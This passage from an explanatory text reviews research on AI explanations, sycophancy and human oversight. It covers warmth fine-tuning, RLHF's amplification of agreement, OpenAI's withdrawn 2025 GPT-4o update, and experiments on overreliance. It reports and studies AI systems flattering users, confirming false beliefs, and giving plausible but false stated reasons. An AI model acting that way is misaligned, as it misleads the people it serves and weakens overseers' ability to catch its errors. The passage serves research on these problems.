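Constrained decoding checks one token at a time. It allows "income" because a valid reason starts with it, and the model can then finish in only one way. The resulting JSON is valid, but it often gives the applicant a reason the model would rarely have written without the constraint. That reason would be plausible but false, like "insufficient income" in the mortgage refusal. The easiest fix is to add the missing reason or an "other" field to the form.

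### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

A format can also affect how well a model solves a problem. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) compared free-form answers with three ways of getting a fixed format. The strictest was JSON mode, a setting that makes the model produce JSON. A looser method only asked for the format in the prompt. The loosest let the model answer in ordinary language and then converted the answer to the required format.

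Strict formats could lower accuracy on problems that needed reasoning but help with classification, where the model picks from a list. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash did significantly better in JSON mode on DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis questions. Tam and co-authors suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented errors in choosing one, while free text could introduce distractions and was harder for a program to read.

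Field order and prompt wording can also lower a model's score in JSON mode, so a lower score doesn't prove that brackets and quotation marks interfere with reasoning. If the first field is "answer", the model has to answer before it has written any working, so it can't use a chain of thought as working memory. It might do much better with a "reasoning" field placed first. If one prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and the other mostly describes the format, the comparison measures the effect of the prompts as well as the format. A fair test would ask for the same reasoning in the same order, with equally good examples, and change only the format.

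The third method, in which models answer freely first and then convert the answer, avoids most of the problem. Nearly all the models did about as well this way as with no format. The exception was LLaMA 3 8B, a small model from Meta, which lost a little accuracy because it made conversion mistakes. The separate translator for checkable maths solutions works on the same principle.

Letting a model answer freely and then converting the answer to JSON improves accuracy only if the conversion is reliable. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it answers freely and 75% of the time when it has to write JSON directly. If the conversion preserves 99% of the right answers, the two-step method is right about 79% of the time. If it preserves fewer than about 94%, the two-step method is less accurate than writing JSON directly. The second step also takes more time and computation, which is wasteful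 for a simple job such as copying an applicant's date of birth into a field.

The models in those tests date from 2024. With today's reasoning models, a developer can leave the chain of thought unrestricted and apply the format only to the final answer. This should remove much of the loss on reasoning problems, but it doesn't help when the form lacks the right option.

The order of the fields also affects whether the reason can explain the decision. If the bank's format puts "decision" before "reason", and the model does no reasoning beforehand, the reason is an after-the-fact explanation that can't have influenced the decision. If "reason" comes first, the decision can depend on it, though the reason may still be unfaithful.

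## Warm and conversational tone against reliability

Suppose the refused applicant tells the bank's chat assistant that she is miserable about the decision and thinks the bank turned her down because she rents her home. In fact renting played no part, and two late payments were the main reason. The assistant's designer can vary at least four things about its reply:

| Setting | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
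| Warmth | "We have refused your application." | "I'm sorry, I know this is disappointing." |
| Conversational style | "Payment history was the principal factor." | "It mostly came down to two late payments." |
| Agreement with the user | "Renting played no part." | "Yes, it was because you rent." |
| Expressed confidence | "Late payments may have played a part." | "Late payments were the main reason." |

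A warm, chatty reply can still correct a user who wrongly blames a disappointing outcome on the fact that she rents: "I'm sorry, I know this is disappointing, but it wasn't because you rent." A cold, formal reply can confirm her mistake. In principle, then, a designer can have warmth without false agreement. But language models learn tone and agreement from the same text, so training that changes one may change the other.

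Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with a user's beliefs whether or not they are correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts agreement as sycophancy only when the model should have corrected or qualified what the user said.

### Five models trained to be warmer

The main experiment on warmth comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations shared by users. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in them to sound warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-8b (8 billion parameters) to GPT-4o, by training them a little further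 on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

Before and after this training, each model wrote free-text responses to questions with known answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task.

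The team also added a sentence to the question that expressed an emotion, a relationship with the model, or how much was at stake. In some versions the user also suggested a wrong answer.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

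According to the abstract, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher. That range presumably describes particular models and conditions, and 7.4 points is a better guide to an ordinary question. The figure for false beliefs includes the roughly 7 points more errors that warm models already made when the user suggested nothing, so the false belief added only about 4.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks on other explanations:

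- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 7.0.
- The team fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
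- Telling a model to be warm in its instructions, without any training, also tended to lower accuracy, but by less and less consistently.

The cold models are the most important of these checks because they suggest that fine-tuning on these conversations does no harm by itself. The team's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, included this check for only two models. The published version adds GPT-4o and is more cautious, replacing "makes" in the title with "can reduce".

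### A reply that blames the training data

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Oxford team never fine-tuned a model on the ShareGPT conversations in their original tone. These are largely long, varied chats, while the tests ask single factual questions. Training on one kind of text can make a model worse at another, whatever the tone, a problem researchers call distribution shift.

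They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. One version kept the original replies, another used warm rewrites, and an adaptive version matched the tone to the subject, such as direct for maths and warm for personal troubles. The table averages the three models' published scores on the four question sources that the two studies share. Higher scores are better.

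| Test | Before | Original tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |

Fine-tuning on the original replies did as much damage as fine-tuning on the warm ones. If the Oxford result were entirely due to warmth, the second column should look like the first. (The averages hide big differences between models. On school maths, the original replies cost Llama 14 points, while the warm ones gained it 2.)

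Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples, mostly from the same sources as their tests. Even uniformly warm training on this set left most scores close to their original values. They conclude that warmth wasn't the root cause of the earlier losses, and that matching both the data and the tone to the task improves empathy and reliability together.

The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. Practice on questions like those in the test would help a model in any tone. Adaptive tone also had mixed effects, raising Qwen's honesty score by 20 points but lowering Llama's by 8 and reducing five of Qwen's six empathy measures.

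One result counts against the paper's title. On the matched data, uniform warmth lowered the honesty score of all three models, from an average of 50% to 35%, while the average was 52% with adaptive tone. Both versions used the same user prompts, so distribution shift can't easily explain the difference.

### What survives both studies

The two teams used different tests. Most of Shi and colleagues' factual tests were multiple choice or required an exact answer. The Oxford team also found little loss on a multiple-choice test. Its losses came from open-ended answers, where a model can soften or drop a correction. Shi and colleagues wrote emotional versions of their questions but didn't try them on the models fine-tuned on ShareGPT, so the largest Oxford effects, with sad or mistaken users, still have no neutral comparison.

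Neither control isolates the effect of warmth. In the second study, GPT-4o wrote the warm replies but not the neutral ones, so its rewriting could have improved the warm replies in general and hidden any harm from warmth. The Oxford team avoided this by using GPT-4o to write both its warm and its cold replies. But the cold replies were also direct and concise, which might improve accuracy enough to hide damage from the training data. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations and a higher learning rate, so each model had more opportunity to lose what it had learned earlier.

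Both studies support the claim that fine-tuning a model for tone can make it less accurate, so a developer who does this has to retest its accuracy. Both also found that warmth can reduce accuracy without any fine-tuning. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the Oxford team's warm instructions, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%, though their scoring may have marked some paraphrased answers wrong. The same instructions cut Llama's medical reasoning score from 43% to 22% but raised its maths score from 39% to 65%, so warmth doesn't reduce accuracy on every task. It is still unknown how much of the Oxford team's 7.4 points came from warmth and how much from the data.

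A better experiment would have GPT-4o rewrite the same conversations in a warmer tone, in a colder tone, and in different words but the same tone. Researchers would fine-tune the same models on each version and ask them open-ended questions, with and without expressions of sadness and false beliefs. If, for example, the same-tone version added 3 points of error and the warm version added 7, the data and the rewriting would account for 3 points and warmth for the other 4. The researchers would also have to check that the rewrites kept the original facts. The Oxford team compared a random sample of 50 rewrites with the originals, but if GPT-4o had dropped corrections elsewhere, worse answers in the training data could also have contributed to the models' errors.

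### How preference training can favour agreement

In both studies, most of the training had models imitate example replies. Commercial chatbots usually go through preference training as well, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has three steps:

1. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score.
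3. Developers train the language model to write replies that get high scores.

If people tend to choose replies that agree with them, the scores will favour agreement, and so will the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In the usual kind of reward model, the probability that people prefer reply $y$ to reply $y'$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

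where $r$ is the score. Suppose that when a user is wrong, people choose the reply that agrees over the one that corrects the mistake 60% of the time. The agreeable reply then scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

In an idealised version of the third step, training multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number $\beta$ is how hard training pushes towards high scores. In this example, each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A model that agreed with false claims 30% of the time before training would change like this:

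| $\beta$ | Agrees with the false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 5 | 76% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore produce a model that agrees more often than they would have chosen. The result also depends on how often the model agreed to begin with. A model that started at 1% would reach only 7% at the strongest setting.

With gentle training, agreement grows if agreeable replies score higher on average than corrections. With stronger training, a few flattering replies with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops it from growing. Here the penalty would be 0.41, which cancels the raters' preference and keeps agreement at 30%. To apply it, a developer needs some way to detect when a reply agrees with a user who is wrong.

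Whether people really prefer agreement depends on whom developers ask, and about what. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies in three collections of human choices:

| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

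Excluding ties, HH-RLHF raters chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the example. But these figures include cases where the user was right, and the preference for agreement was often largest when agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

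So people's liking for flattery is not the only possible reason that models learn to flatter. A model could also learn to agree from raters who did nothing wrong. If most users in the data are right, raters correctly give high scores to answers that agree with them, and the model may then also agree with users who are wrong.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which was then used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

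OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes user feedback probably added to the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

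This fits the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe, but it is the company's own early assessment. OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its reward signals or show what would have happened without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much that change mattered. The case is also better evidence about agreement than about warmth, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't isolate tone.

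OpenAI's tests before the release missed the model's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI overruled them because of the positive user results. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show that they like it for the wrong reason, especially when the model was trained on similar feedback. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good.

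OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect in a test of 14 models, where placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

### Setting warmth and agreement separately

Developers can try to control warmth and accuracy separately by telling a model which takes priority. Shi and colleagues wrote instructions that put accuracy first and allowed warmth only where it didn't lead the model to hedge a correct answer or accept a wrong claim. Compared with plain instructions to be direct and concise, their instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's honesty score from 12% to 66% and Llama's from 50% to 85%. Both models also scored slightly higher for empathy.

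On a separate test of sycophancy, GPT-4o-mini still sided with the user 89% of the time and Llama 77%. The test mostly asks for opinions on philosophy, politics and AI research, so agreeing isn't necessarily an error, but a model that agrees this often is mostly repeating the user's view.

Newer models have the same difficulty. *FIGS* (2026) scores sycophancy separately from failures to acknowledge a user's feelings, and tests eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely failed to acknowledge feelings. Telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven failed to acknowledge feelings significantly more often. In a smaller test with four models, instructions that explicitly allowed warmth still had this side effect in two. Sycophancy and warmth can therefore be partly separated in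 current models, but an instruction about one often changes the other.

The same thing can happen when a language model does the grading during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a grader favour agreement. They then trained a small model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The effect is small, and randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions, but it suggests that a developer who rewards empathy should tell the grader not to mark a response down for correcting a mistake.

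Designers need to control how confident an assistant sounds separately from how warm it sounds, because hedging can be a polite way to agree. If the assistant tells the applicant that many things can affect a decision and renting may be one of them, it hasn't said anything clearly false, but she will still believe that renting played a part. The bank's records show that it didn't, so the assistant should say so plainly. If the records didn't settle the question, that answer would be overconfident, and readers tend to take confident wording as a sign of accuracy.

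The bank could test its assistant by asking the same question neutrally, with sadness, with a false belief, and with both sadness and a false belief. It would then give each reply separate scores for getting the facts right, correcting any false belief, acknowledging her feelings, and expressing confidence that matches the records.

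## How explanations and fluent text change what people accept

People overrely on AI when they accept bad advice and underrely on it when they reject good advice. An explanation that simply raises trust reduces underreliance but increases overreliance, so it doesn't necessarily support oversight.

### Why more trust can mean worse decisions

Suppose a bank's AI system recommends one of several credit limits for each customer, and 80% of its recommendations are right. A loan officer can accept a recommendation, or set it aside and work out the limit herself. When she works it out herself, she is right 70% of the time. (Sometimes she arrives at the limit the system had recommended.)

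Without an explanation, she accepts 85% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. For 100 customers, that means she accepts 68 right recommendations and 12 wrong ones. She works out the other 20 limits herself and gets 14 of them right, so the bank sets 82 limits correctly.

The table compares this with three alternatives. Each sum starts with the right recommendations she accepts, and the brackets contain the right and wrong ones she rejects.

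| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Sum | Correct limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 60% | 68 + 0.7 × (12 + 8) | 82.0% |
| Explanation that only persuades | 95% | 90% | 76 + 0.7 × (4 + 2) | 80.2% |
| Explanation that helps her tell right from wrong | 90% | 30% | 72 + 0.7 × (8 + 14) | 87.4% |
| No explanation, but the AI is right 83% of the time | 85% | 60% | 70.55 + 0.7 × (12.45 + 6.8) | 84.0% |

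The persuasive explanation leads the bank employee to accept 94% of the advice instead of 80%, and her decisions get worse. She accepts slightly less of it, 78%, when given the helpful explanation, but her decisions get much better. A bank that measured success by how much its staff trusted the system would wrongly choose the persuasive explanation.

The example also shows how much model accuracy the bank could give up for a helpful explanation. If that explanation requires a simpler model and the officer's acceptance rates stay the same, the simpler model needs to be right only about 73% of the time to match the 84.0% in the last row. If the explanation only persuades the officer, the bank loses accuracy both from the simpler model and from the officer's decisions.

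More generally, let $p$ be how often the AI is right and $q$ how often the officer is right after rejecting its advice. If an explanation changes her acceptance of right advice by $\Delta a$ and of wrong advice by $\Delta b$, the accuracy of her decisions changes by

$$p(1-q)\,\Delta a - (1-p)\,q\,\Delta b$$

With the numbers above, this is $0.24\,\Delta a - 0.14\,\Delta b$. An explanation that raised both acceptance rates by 10 points would add one point of accuracy, because the officer would defer more often to a system that is more accurate than she is. If she and the system were equally accurate, the same explanation would add nothing. Therefore, when the AI in an experiment is much more accurate than the participants, an explanation that merely persuades them can appear to have improved their understanding.

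### Seeing the weights and missing the third bathroom

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that added an amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some participants saw these amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

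People who could see how a model used two facts about each apartment were the best at guessing what it would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people given a black-box model that used eight facts, even though following the model would have made them more accurate.

More worryingly, people in the first experiment who could see the model's workings did less to correct one of its mistakes than people who couldn't. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. The test statistics imply a difference between the groups of about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary), and it was between 0.3 and 0.4 in two of the other experiments. These effects are small to moderate, but they are the opposite of what supporters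 of transparency expect.

In the remaining experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and transparency made no difference to how well they corrected it. The team suspected that the visible numbers had distracted people from the apartment, so they tested a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped people correct the price, and the disadvantage of transparency disappeared. A bank could use both remedies cheaply, by asking staff for their own view first and flagging unusual applications.

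The finding is limited to one kind of model, one topic, and two or three odd apartments. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the model's workings made no significant difference to how far people departed from its price.

### When the AI and the person are equally good

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a weakness in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI system that explained its answers. But the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so relying on it entirely would have improved accuracy more than showing people its answers and explanations.

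Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from a law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people took part in each version of each task. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the reasoning questions.

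On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time. Adding highlights to explain the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. On the other tasks, explanations also did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence score.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people who saw the explanation did about 5% better than the confidence-only group when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on books, so participants learned to be wary of it.

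The researchers also tested a display that explained the AI's second choice as well as its first when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the uncertain answers less often, as they should, but their overall accuracy didn't rise significantly. A person who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. For beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw an expert-written version of these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, although the first group's decisions weren't significantly better.

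### Explanations that are easy to check

The clearest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from five maze studies with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions, it also highlighted its path through the maze, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

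The team expected people to weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. An explanation saves little effort in an easy maze, where people can see the way out themselves, but in a hard maze, following a highlighted line is much easier than searching for a route. If the explanation is hard to follow, people might as well trust the AI or solve the maze alone.

The results mostly fit. The table gives the estimated reduction in overreliance on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points. If an interval includes zero, there may have been no reduction.

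| Comparison | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path or none, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path or none, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path or none, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path or written directions, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 50-cent bonus or 1-cent bonus, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

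The written directions ("left, up, right…") described a path, as the highlights did, but didn't reduce overreliance compared with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may well be above zero.

These studies show that overreliance isn't inevitable, and that people check more when checking is easy and mistakes cost them money. But a maze path is an unusually good explanation because it proves the answer. Anyone who follows it to an exit without crossing a wall knows that the exit is right, even if the AI found it by some other method. A list of reasons for refusing a loan doesn't prove that the refusal is right, since the applicant may really have two late payments and the refusal may still be a mistake. Designers can apply the maze result most directly when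 readers can test an answer themselves, for example by redoing a calculation or looking up a quotation.

### Human-AI teams across 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put results from different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

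| Comparison | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI advice helped people, but on average it would have been better to let either the person or the AI, whichever was more accurate, decide alone. The estimated benefit of AI advice may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for the comparison with the more accurate of the two.

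Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. This does not prove that explanations never matter, because the analysis pools good and bad ones, and any benefit from good explanations could cancel out harm from persuasive ones. The experiments also varied enormously, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

Who was better at the task did matter. In one set of experiments, people were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews (55% against 73%), and together they reached 69%. People were better than the same kind of AI at classifying pictures of birds (81% against 73%), and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

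This makes oversight harder as AI systems improve. If the bank's system were right 95% of the time and the loan officer behaved as she did without an explanation, she would lower the accuracy to 92.1%, because she would replace more right answers with wrong ones than she would correct. Even with the helpful explanation, accuracy would be only 94.6%. The bank might still want her to review decisions, because accuracy counts all errors equally and she may be able to catch the rare ones that ruin a customer.

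### Fluent and long answers

Most of those experiments used systems that classify or score things. Language models add a difficulty because they write fluently even when they are wrong.

In an early study of machine translation, *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) surveyed people who saw good translations mixed with bad ones. Some of the bad translations were clumsy but had the right meaning, while others read well but had the wrong meaning. People reacted strongly to the clumsy ones and were much less concerned about the wrong ones. Because this was a pilot study, it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. At the time, clumsy language could at least alert readers to a possible mistranslation, but current models rarely produce clumsy language.

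Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation that its answer is wrong. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

Across random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants who saw the models' usual explanations were more confident in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes, but little of it reached the reader. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, though the team had deliberately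 included many questions on which the models were unsure.

In a second experiment, the team varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, the short ones had 24 to 34, and the shortest replies gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. People were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest replies.

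Wording worked better than length. Participants were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When the team reanalysed only the cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal probability, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that matching wording to the model's probability would help, but the team didn't test an assistant that adjusts its wording as it answers.

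Even then, participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Rejecting the model's answers didn't help because their replacements were no better. The loan officer gained from rejecting bad advice only because she could work out 70% of the limits herself.

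### Explanations against sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question, sometimes adding an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The researchers prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity.

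The second and third columns show how often people gave the same answer as the assistant. The last two columns are calculated from these figures and show how often people would be right overall if the assistant were right 50% or 80% of the time.

| What people saw | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People right (assistant 50%) | People right (assistant 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
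| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Participants agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as oversight requires.

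Kim and colleagues stress that explanations increase overreliance, and they did. But in these figures people were also right more often overall with an explanation than with a bare answer, and the advantage grows with the assistant's accuracy. A company could truthfully report that explanations improved its users' decisions while those users were accepting more of its mistakes. (The calculation assumes that people would react in the same way to a more accurate assistant.)

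Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, participants said they would probably ask one 65% of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 28%. People are therefore less likely to ask the question that would expose a wrong answer when it comes with a good explanation.

The sources helped even though people clicked on them in only about a quarter of cases. They may help less in ordinary use, because the links in the experiment were all real and relevant. Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages cited in Google's health overviews often didn't support the text. Some of Kim's participants also took the mere presence of links as a sign that the answer was credible.

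Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil more than two thirds of South America's population, but its own figures, about 213 million out of 430 million, make it about half. People relied on these wrong answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations. Like the wall in the maze, a contradiction is visible to a reader who doesn't know the subject. But the contradictions arose by chance, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. And if a model writes more consistently, readers get fewer such clues, even when its answers are wrong.

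### Testing judgment directly

Many experiments ask people how much they trust a system, but trust ratings don't show whether an explanation was helpful or only persuasive. Several experiments from 2026 deliberately include wrong answers and record whether people catch them.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), each participant judges eight answers, four of them wrong, and loses 25 cents of their bonus for each one they misjudge. Participants see the answer alone or with one of four additions: the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer is right, or arguments for and against the answer. Comparing the last two conditions shows whether a one-sided argument misleads people.

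*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tests whether people can locate an error inserted at a known step. This is a better test than asking whether there is an error, because a participant who suspects everything would do well on that question but badly at finding the error. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) goes further by counting how often people's feedback leads the model to correct its answer.

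Other designs deal with different confusions. In *Graphionale* (2026), people answer each question before and after they read the model's reasoning, so researchers can separate what they already believed from what the text changed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) doesn't tell participants whether their adviser is a person or a language model, which separates their reaction to the advice from their reaction to the label. (That comparison isn't fully random, since almost half of the people in the language model group were there because no human partner had been available.)

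Participants are probably more alert than they would be at work when a study makes half the answers wrong or asks them to look for errors. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) avoids part of this problem. The researchers planted false information in a chatbot's replies while people worked on timed tasks with a search engine open beside the chatbot, then measured how much of the false information ended up in the finished work. This setup is closer to how people use chatbots, and to how errors get into a report or a credit file.

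### Trained overseers and developers

Most of these experiments tested members of the public, usually online and on tasks they had just learned. A loan officer knows her subject and can phone an applicant's employer, which the AI can't. But she may also have 80 files to review in a day, and may see so few errors that she stops looking for them. It is unclear whether explanations would help her more or less than they helped the people in these experiments.

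Few studies help settle whether explanations help experts more than the public. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined included some with doctors, and the type of participant made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. But that result doesn't show whether explanations help doctors more, and the team had too few studies to detect such an interaction. Teams had an advantage when the people were better than the AI, which suggests that expertise helps, but this evidence comes mainly from comparing different tasks. A direct test would compare trained and untrained people on the same task. The contractors who checked maths solutions in the prover-verifier study are closer to real overseers, though they had to work very quickly.

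Developers can use an explanation to look for faults in the model itself, rather than to decide whether to accept a single recommendation. In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that their model put a very large value on bathrooms, so they knew it would make a bad prediction for an apartment with too many of them. Participants saw the same number on their screens, but it didn't help them, probably because they were trying to price an apartment and weren't looking for a flaw. Rudin's team in New York also found errors in their data by reading their models.

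These are skilled people's accounts of their own successes, with no comparison group of developers working without explanations. Some evidence also suggests that expertise doesn't protect people from persuasion. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them, though the research relied on the data scientists' own ratings of their trust.

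Explanations can be worth having even if they help developers find only a few faults, because fixing one fault can prevent many wrong decisions. If a bank makes 100,000 decisions a year and a fault makes 2% of them wrong, a developer who finds and fixes it prevents 2,000 wrong decisions a year, while a loan officer who catches a wrong recommendation prevents one.

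## What the public, professionals and the law ask for

A bank can use its own records to measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a model that people can understand. Whether a good reason for a decision justifies that loss is a value judgment that can't be made from the records alone, and an applicant, a loan officer and a legislator may each judge it differently.

### What the public chooses

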